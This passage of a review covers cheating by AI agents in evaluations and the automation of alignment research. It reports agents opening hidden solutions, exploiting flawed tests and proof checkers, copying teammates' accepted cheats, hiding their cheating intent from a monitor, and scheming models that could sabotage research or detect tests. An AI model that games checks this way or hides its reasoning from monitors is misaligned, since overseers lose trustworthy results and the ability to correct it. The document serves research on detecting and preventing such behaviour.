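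| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid an information leak | Do not open solutions or tests | Do not read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

For four of the models, a general warning roughly halved the rate, and a hint about the kind of shortcut reduced it to a few percent. Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic case, because the people running a loop usually don't know which loopholes it has.

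Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the general warning than without it. If the runs are independent, the difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but the warning clearly did not affect Gemini as it did the other models. In one log, Gemini considered whether using the reference solution might be an exploit and decided it was legitimate problem-solving.

A very specific rule can also leave gaps. When GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of the folder, it reasoned that running the files might still be allowed.

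CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025) advises evaluators to state exactly which rules they intend to enforce, and to enforce them, so that a model can't gain by ignoring them. Rules can be too broad. CAISI once forbade agents to look up any further information about a software flaw, although a human researcher would normally download and study the program's source code. The new rule allows agents to study the source code but bans published analyses of the flaw. Clearer rules also reduced false alarms from the models that review CAISI's logs.

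Agents may cheat less if they can report a broken test instead of exploiting it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) reports that a tool for reporting faults, combined with a policy against cheating, significantly reduced reward hacking and helped uncover defects in the tests.

### Cheating despite layered defences

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines warnings, isolation and auditing. It gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to build another agent that could solve problems in mathematics, science or programming. The answers were on a separate machine, and agents could not request a score on the final test until development had ended. Software also limited and recorded their use of language models. The instructions for the mathematics task banned outside models and downloaded test sets, under threat of disqualification.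 A Claude agent audited each run afterwards.

The auditor flagged 5 of the 117 runs, but none of the five had inflated its test score, so the isolation worked even though the written ban had not fully deterred the agents. One of GPT-5.3-Codex's flagged runs scored 1.7% on the mathematics test, well below the 25% and 38% of its two clean runs. During the challenge's development, the same model had used a flaw in the scoring service to extract all 591 science practice questions and their answers. This didn't help it on the final test, which used different questions.

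Lu and colleagues also wanted to test the auditor on known cases of cheating. When they told models directly to attack the evaluation, the models nearly always refused. The researchers then withheld the access key that the agents needed to do the task properly. The agent broke the rules in seven of eight trials and produced valid work anyway in the other. Withholding the key therefore led to cheating more often than directly requesting it did. A broken tool could accidentally have the same effect in a research loop if it prevents agents from doing the task honestly.

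The auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight trials. But only one trial was honest, so the result provides almost no evidence about how often the auditor raises false alarms. With only eight trials, the true agreement rate could also be as low as about 69%, at 95% confidence.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Research loops increasingly use teams of agents that read each other's work, so one agent's cheating can affect the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. It could submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed just to pass the test.

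Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, before there was anything to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone had that sentence in their instructions, 30 of 68 cheated.

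Rejecting cheats did not fully stop other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that agents treat the "accepted" label as permission. The record also gives them working code for a test that can't be passed without cheating, which would explain why they copy rejected cheats too.

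Vaid also connected 256 agents in networks where each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the work was labelled as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. 70% of them did, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

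These rates come from a setting that strongly favours cheating, because honest work could never pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. The rates also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

A similar spread has happened among agents doing research. According to the technology site tbreak, Google DeepMind researchers had 100 Gemini agents work on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in a lightweight proof checker, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through a shared library to all the remaining open problems. Other agents checked the fakes and filed complaints without human prompting.

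A leaderboard has much the same effect as Vaid's "accepted" label, because it shows other agents which results the evaluator rewarded. On the forum shared by Anthropic's nine agents, a hack could have spread the same way as a good idea. Vaid's results suggest checking each submission before other agents can see it, because a later rejection leaves the cheat in view. This would slow the exchange of honest ideas, which is the forum's main purpose.

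Warnings also work best early, before the record shows a cheat as accepted. When the cheat had no label, one warning from an honest teammate cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. But 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted. In an experiment with one cheater in each team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

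### The cost of detection errors

Suppose a loop produces 1,000 apparent improvements, 50 of them gamed, and a monitor flags 80% of the gamed results and 10% of the genuine ones. It will flag 40 gamed results and 95 genuine ones, so about 70% of the flagged results will be genuine. Discarding every flagged result would remove a tenth of the genuine improvements.

Valid results rejected as gamed might well include some of the best. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that CAISI gives its reviewing models the intended solution to each task, which made them better at recognising unintended ones. In early versions, CAISI sometimes had the models flag every successful solution that differed from the intended one, and people then sorted out the false alarms. An open research problem has no intended solution to compare with, and an unfamiliar method that works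 is what automated research is meant to find.

It is therefore better to inspect a flagged result more closely than to reject it automatically. CAISI combines several models' verdicts and has the models cite the relevant messages, so that a person can check the verdicts quickly. Terminal-Bench plans to have an agent judge every passing run on its public leaderboard and to let submitters challenge the agent's findings. Inspection can also save the useful part of a gamed result, such as the engineering in Codex's program for recognising Quran verses.

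In the example, the monitor misses 10 gamed results, only about 1% of the 865 it lets through. But if those 10 have unusually high scores, later candidates will inherit their tricks. Li and colleagues point out that the same scores often serve as rewards for training agents, in which case rewarding a missed hack trains the next model to cheat.

Adding the monitor to the reward does not reliably solve this. Vaid cites an earlier experiment in which developers penalised a model whenever a monitor found evidence of cheating in its written reasoning. Under heavy training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it intended to. Removing flagged runs from the training data could have a milder effect of the same kind, because the cheating left in the data is the kind the monitor doesn't detect.

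## Automated alignment research, where the result is hard to check

The gamed results described so far were caught because someone could check them another way. Outsiders reran Sakana's kernels, METR repeated the speedrun's training runs, and hidden tests exposed the fake compiler. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, often has no second check. Its hardest question is how a powerful system will act when people can't supervise it or can't follow its work. Nobody can safely answer that by giving the system a chance to do serious harm and watching what it does.

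Researchers therefore study weaker models and use stand-ins such as honesty tests, then judge what the results imply for the real case. If that judgement is too favourable, the mistake may not show until the system is in use. If the system then helps align its successor, the mistake carries over. For this reason, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that results in this field should stay provisional until other teams have tried hard to break them.

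### Which alignment problems have a score

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay from April 2025, sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A precise metric improves or doesn't | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding that a model trained to write insecure code also misbehaves elsewhere |
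| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Judging a strategy for controlling systems that do not exist yet |

Problems whose outcomes can be graded belong in the top row. A problem's row depends on what tests are available, not on how deep the thinking is. Relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its predictions. Problems can move up the table when new tests become available. For example, ideas about models that only pretend to be aligned were once largely theoretical, but researchers can now test some of them on real models.

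People can judge some things reliably without a precise metric. For example, they can recognise a picture of a bus even though they can't fully specify what makes it one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about a narrower group of tasks they call hard-to-supervise, which have no clear criteria and which people systematically misjudge.

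### Ten failures that agents tried to fix

The largest test of automated alignment research so far is in the top row. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents work on ten known failures that have public benchmarks. The study came from Anthropic and its fellowship programme and appeared in August.

Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and got scores from a separate evaluator. It could see which benchmarks counted but not their questions, and it could not use a stronger model to produce training data. Before each run, it had to write a short paper describing the method, and a monitor compared the paper with the code.

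Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each benchmark, the evaluator measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean of these results, which is the nth root of the product of n numbers. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

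For comparison, 28 researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours per idea. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had published on at least one of the ten failures. The figures in the table come from the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best agent method | Human ideas | Hours until agents passed the best one |
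|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% | 5 | 0.0 |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | 79% | 3 | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 4 | 6.7 |
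| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | none | |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | none | |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | none | |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief | 26% | 4 | 7.4 |

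The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. The best human idea closed 10% of the gap on jailbreaks, and every human idea scored zero on reward hacking and social bias.

This comparison heavily favours the agents. The researchers each submitted a written proposal and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents made roughly 150 scored attempts per failure and the study reports the best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. Their example suggests that repeated attempts mattered more than the ideas. On deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method both centred on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it, but nobody tuned the settings in the human proposal, which it described as starting values.

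Starting the agents from human ideas did not help either. They did about as well in 30 runs that began with a researcher's proposal as in 30 runs without one. In the weak-to-strong study, however, assigned directions had improved the results. The difference may be that the agents here first read the large literature on these ten failures. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed a single approach.

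### Further tests of the winning methods

Chen and colleagues tested the methods in three further ways. For each of the ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Some of these benchmarks were closer to the originals than others. The prompt injection test moved from plain text to an agent using tools, but the power seeking test used new games from the same collection.

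The team then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. The largest had only 14 billion parameters.

The third test was an audit with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios and converses with the model under test. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the first model and the judge. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length.

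The size of the improvement varied widely. In three-turn audits, the winning method for prompt injection cut the rating from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to the best possible rating. The winning method for deception closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but its audit rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did just as well in the audit, and one from the bottom did worse than no training, even though it had improved every benchmark.

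A method could score higher on the benchmarks and still do worse in the audit. In one experiment, the agents could train only methods that a language model judged novel. On sycophancy, the winning method under this restriction beat the winner without it on the benchmarks, but it did worse in the audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model.

Using several benchmarks was essential. When the agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it. On the two benchmarks they had not been scored on, the same method closed 2% of one gap and widened the other by 12%.

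The methods also weakened instruction following, which the capability check was too coarse to detect. Scores fell for all ten failures, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. With 200 test prompts, the check rejects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any single drop could be noise, but noise would be unlikely to lower all ten scores. The wording in the abstract changed from "while preserving general capability" in the first version to "largely preserving" in the revised one.

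A monitor later found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts became a reported method, but the monitor may have missed other cheating.

In an early trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on the best dataset, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap measured by Petri. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit used to compare the two versions of Opus 4.8, so the result doesn't establish that they are about equally safe.

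### Behaviour on tests and underlying disposition

Suppose a model lies less under pressure in every test. It may have become more honest, or it may have learned to stick to its usual answer whenever a prompt contains the kind of pressure that researchers tend to write. Both explanations predict good test scores, and their predictions differ only in situations nobody has tried. The unseen benchmarks and the invented audit scenarios make the narrower explanation less likely, but they still cover the same general type of situation.

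Chen and colleagues deliberately chose each unseen benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the original ones, because a fix for one mechanism may not carry over to another. They note that a model that lies under pressure differs from one that lies because it was told to, and their result covers the first kind of lying. Deception that a model plans for its own ends is even further from what they tested, and models this small may not be capable of it.

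A model might also behave well because it detects that it is being tested. In the trials on larger models, the team rejected any method that increased signs of this. The untrained open models had shown almost no such signs, with average ratings of 1.000 and 1.002 on a scale that starts at 1. But the judge could rate only what appeared in the conversation, so a model that detected the test without mentioning it would pass this check.

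Good behaviour in one setting also does not guarantee good behaviour in another. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that the results of an alignment check on a chat model do not carry over to the same model acting as an agent with tools. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains last through further training on other tasks, which a commercial model would usually undergo. Their study is good evidence that training weakened ten measured tendencies in small models, but much weaker evidence of how those models, or stronger ones, would behave in unfamiliar situations with more at stake.

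### Does a benchmark replace human judgement?

The paper's first version argued that this work is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works." The revised version refers instead to evaluations specified in advance, which is more accurate because people made the important choices. They chose the ten failures and the benchmarks for each, approved a benchmark after inspecting roughly 25 questions and 25 answers, and decided how to combine the scores and how much loss of capability to tolerate. Language-model judges produced some of the scores.

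Two further runs illustrate how much such choices matter. Twelve agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve did the same in a 72-billion-parameter model. The score came from the audit. The average harm rating fell from 6.20 to 4.92 in the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 in the larger one, and all ten behaviours improved in both.

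The highest score on the smaller model was 48.0, but the team rejected that method because the model had begun refusing harmless requests. The best accepted method scored 21.6. Over-refusal played a part in 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. Without the rule against over-refusal, the study could have reported more than twice the safety gain for a less useful model. The researchers wrote the rule in advance because they foresaw this shortcut, but they would have had no rule against a side effect they hadn't foreseen.

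Fixing the evaluation beforehand holds every method to the same standard, lets critics examine that standard, and prevents a persuasive write-up from changing the result. But people still have to make a judgement, only earlier, and a mistake in that judgement affects every method the agents try. A benchmark lets people rank methods without further argument, though they still have to decide what the ranking implies about safety.

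### Has the bottleneck moved to designing metrics?

Wen and colleagues concluded from the weak-to-strong study that designing evaluations is replacing coming up with and testing ideas as the main bottleneck in alignment research. Chen and colleagues propose a division of labour consistent with this, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. On this view, automation frees researchers to work on the vaguer problems that most need their judgement.

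Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this judgement is good enough. They consider a programme in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next. The programme has to end in an overall assessment of how likely the next generation is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. They argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves.

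Automated alignment research is hard to check partly because somebody must decide what each experiment implies about a system that nobody can test directly. Agents trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss, because training removes the ones that reviewers notice. Some mistakes may also be unlike any a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Agents also produce more research than people can review carefully, and some of it may eventually rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

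Combining evidence from several tests is also difficult. Suppose that a safe model passes each of ten tests, while a scheming model has an even chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, a scheming model passes all ten about once in 1,000 tries, so ten passes would reduce the probability of scheming from 50% to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a mistaken assumption that would let any scheming model through. Ten passes would then reduce the probability only to about 9%. Even if each paper reported its own test correctly, a conclusion that treated the tests as independent would greatly understate the probability of scheming. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share such assumptions.

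In most sciences, later work corrects errors of this kind. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and relativity theory led physicists to abandon the idea. In alignment, the correction might come only after people have deployed a dangerous system.

This argument is about future research, and no measurement of how often reviewers miss serious errors accompanies it. People caught the failures that Bowkis and colleagues cite from current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. But the weak-to-strong study supports part of their case, since its designers predicted none of the shortcuts in their own metric. The disagreement also depends on what "designing metrics" includes. People can clearly build useful tests of sycophancy. But if designing metrics also includes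 judging whether a set of tests adequately covers a future system's behaviour, the bottleneck has moved to the kind of task that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise.

### Starting with what experiments can check

Carlsmith accepts that conceptual work is hard to evaluate but is more hopeful about automating alignment research in stages. People have a good record of judging experimental science, and experiments on AI models are fast and give researchers unusually full access to the models. Agents could therefore take over experimental alignment research first and do an enormous amount of it. Much of that work would go into better ways of evaluating research, which people could then use to automate the conceptual work.

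Some of these methods would examine the research itself. Two AI systems might debate a claim before a human judge, or people might split a hard question into parts they can assess. Other methods would examine the system that produced the research, by studying how its behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones or by inspecting its internal workings. The immediate goal is to get a system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, which is easier than aligning one far more intelligent than people. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this goal can be reached without a major conceptual advance that experiments cannot test.

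Bowkis and colleagues see less of a boundary between the stages. Even an agent that runs routine safety tests has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous conversation. Splitting up a hard question may leave parts that still need expert judgement, and existing methods do not cover how to recombine answers whose errors are related. Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly a conceptual project, but the two sides disagree about how much untestable judgement the early stages need and whether people can supply it reliably.

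A scheming system would make all of this harder, because it could sabotage research in ways designed to escape review, or withhold its best work. Carlsmith prefers either to use systems that do not scheme, perhaps because they pursue only short, limited tasks, or to detect scheming and prevent it. Using a schemer anyway, while accepting only work that people can check thoroughly, would be a dangerous temporary measure, better suited to experiments than to conceptual arguments.

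In *can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith finds it somewhat reassuring that poor evaluation also slows other AI research, because this gives companies a reason to improve evaluation. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that developers can ultimately measure AI's capabilities by revenue and can recover from failures, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty. Capabilities research might then be easier to automate than alignment research, however much effort goes into alignment.

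### From problems with answers to problems without them

Wen and colleagues suggest that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with problems that have no score. If a strong model could learn to do excellent work from flawed supervision, people could train it on conceptual research using their own imperfect judgements. But researchers can measure whether a method works only where they already have the correct answers. A method that corrects a small model's mistakes may not correct the mistakes that human experts share.

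Better evidence would come from tasks whose answers are known to someone but hidden from the people being tested. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory from an AI system's training data, then having physicists from other fields use the system to reproduce them. Researchers could also plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests with experts and non-experts, and an exercise where one team hides errors in a body of research and another tries to find them. They also propose testing whether agents can combine related pieces of evidence without becoming overconfident.

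For these tests to support automation, people with AI help would have to agree with the experts much more often than people without it, including on questions that people without help confidently get wrong. The benefit would also have to persist as tasks moved further beyond what non-experts could judge alone. Carlsmith describes the same idea for training. If researchers can grade problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model at level 1 and see how well it does at level 2.

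Success at level 2 makes success at level 3 more likely but does not prove it. This inference would be stronger if it had held across many subjects and several earlier steps in difficulty. It would fail for a scheming system, which could answer honestly only when it suspected that people already knew the answer.
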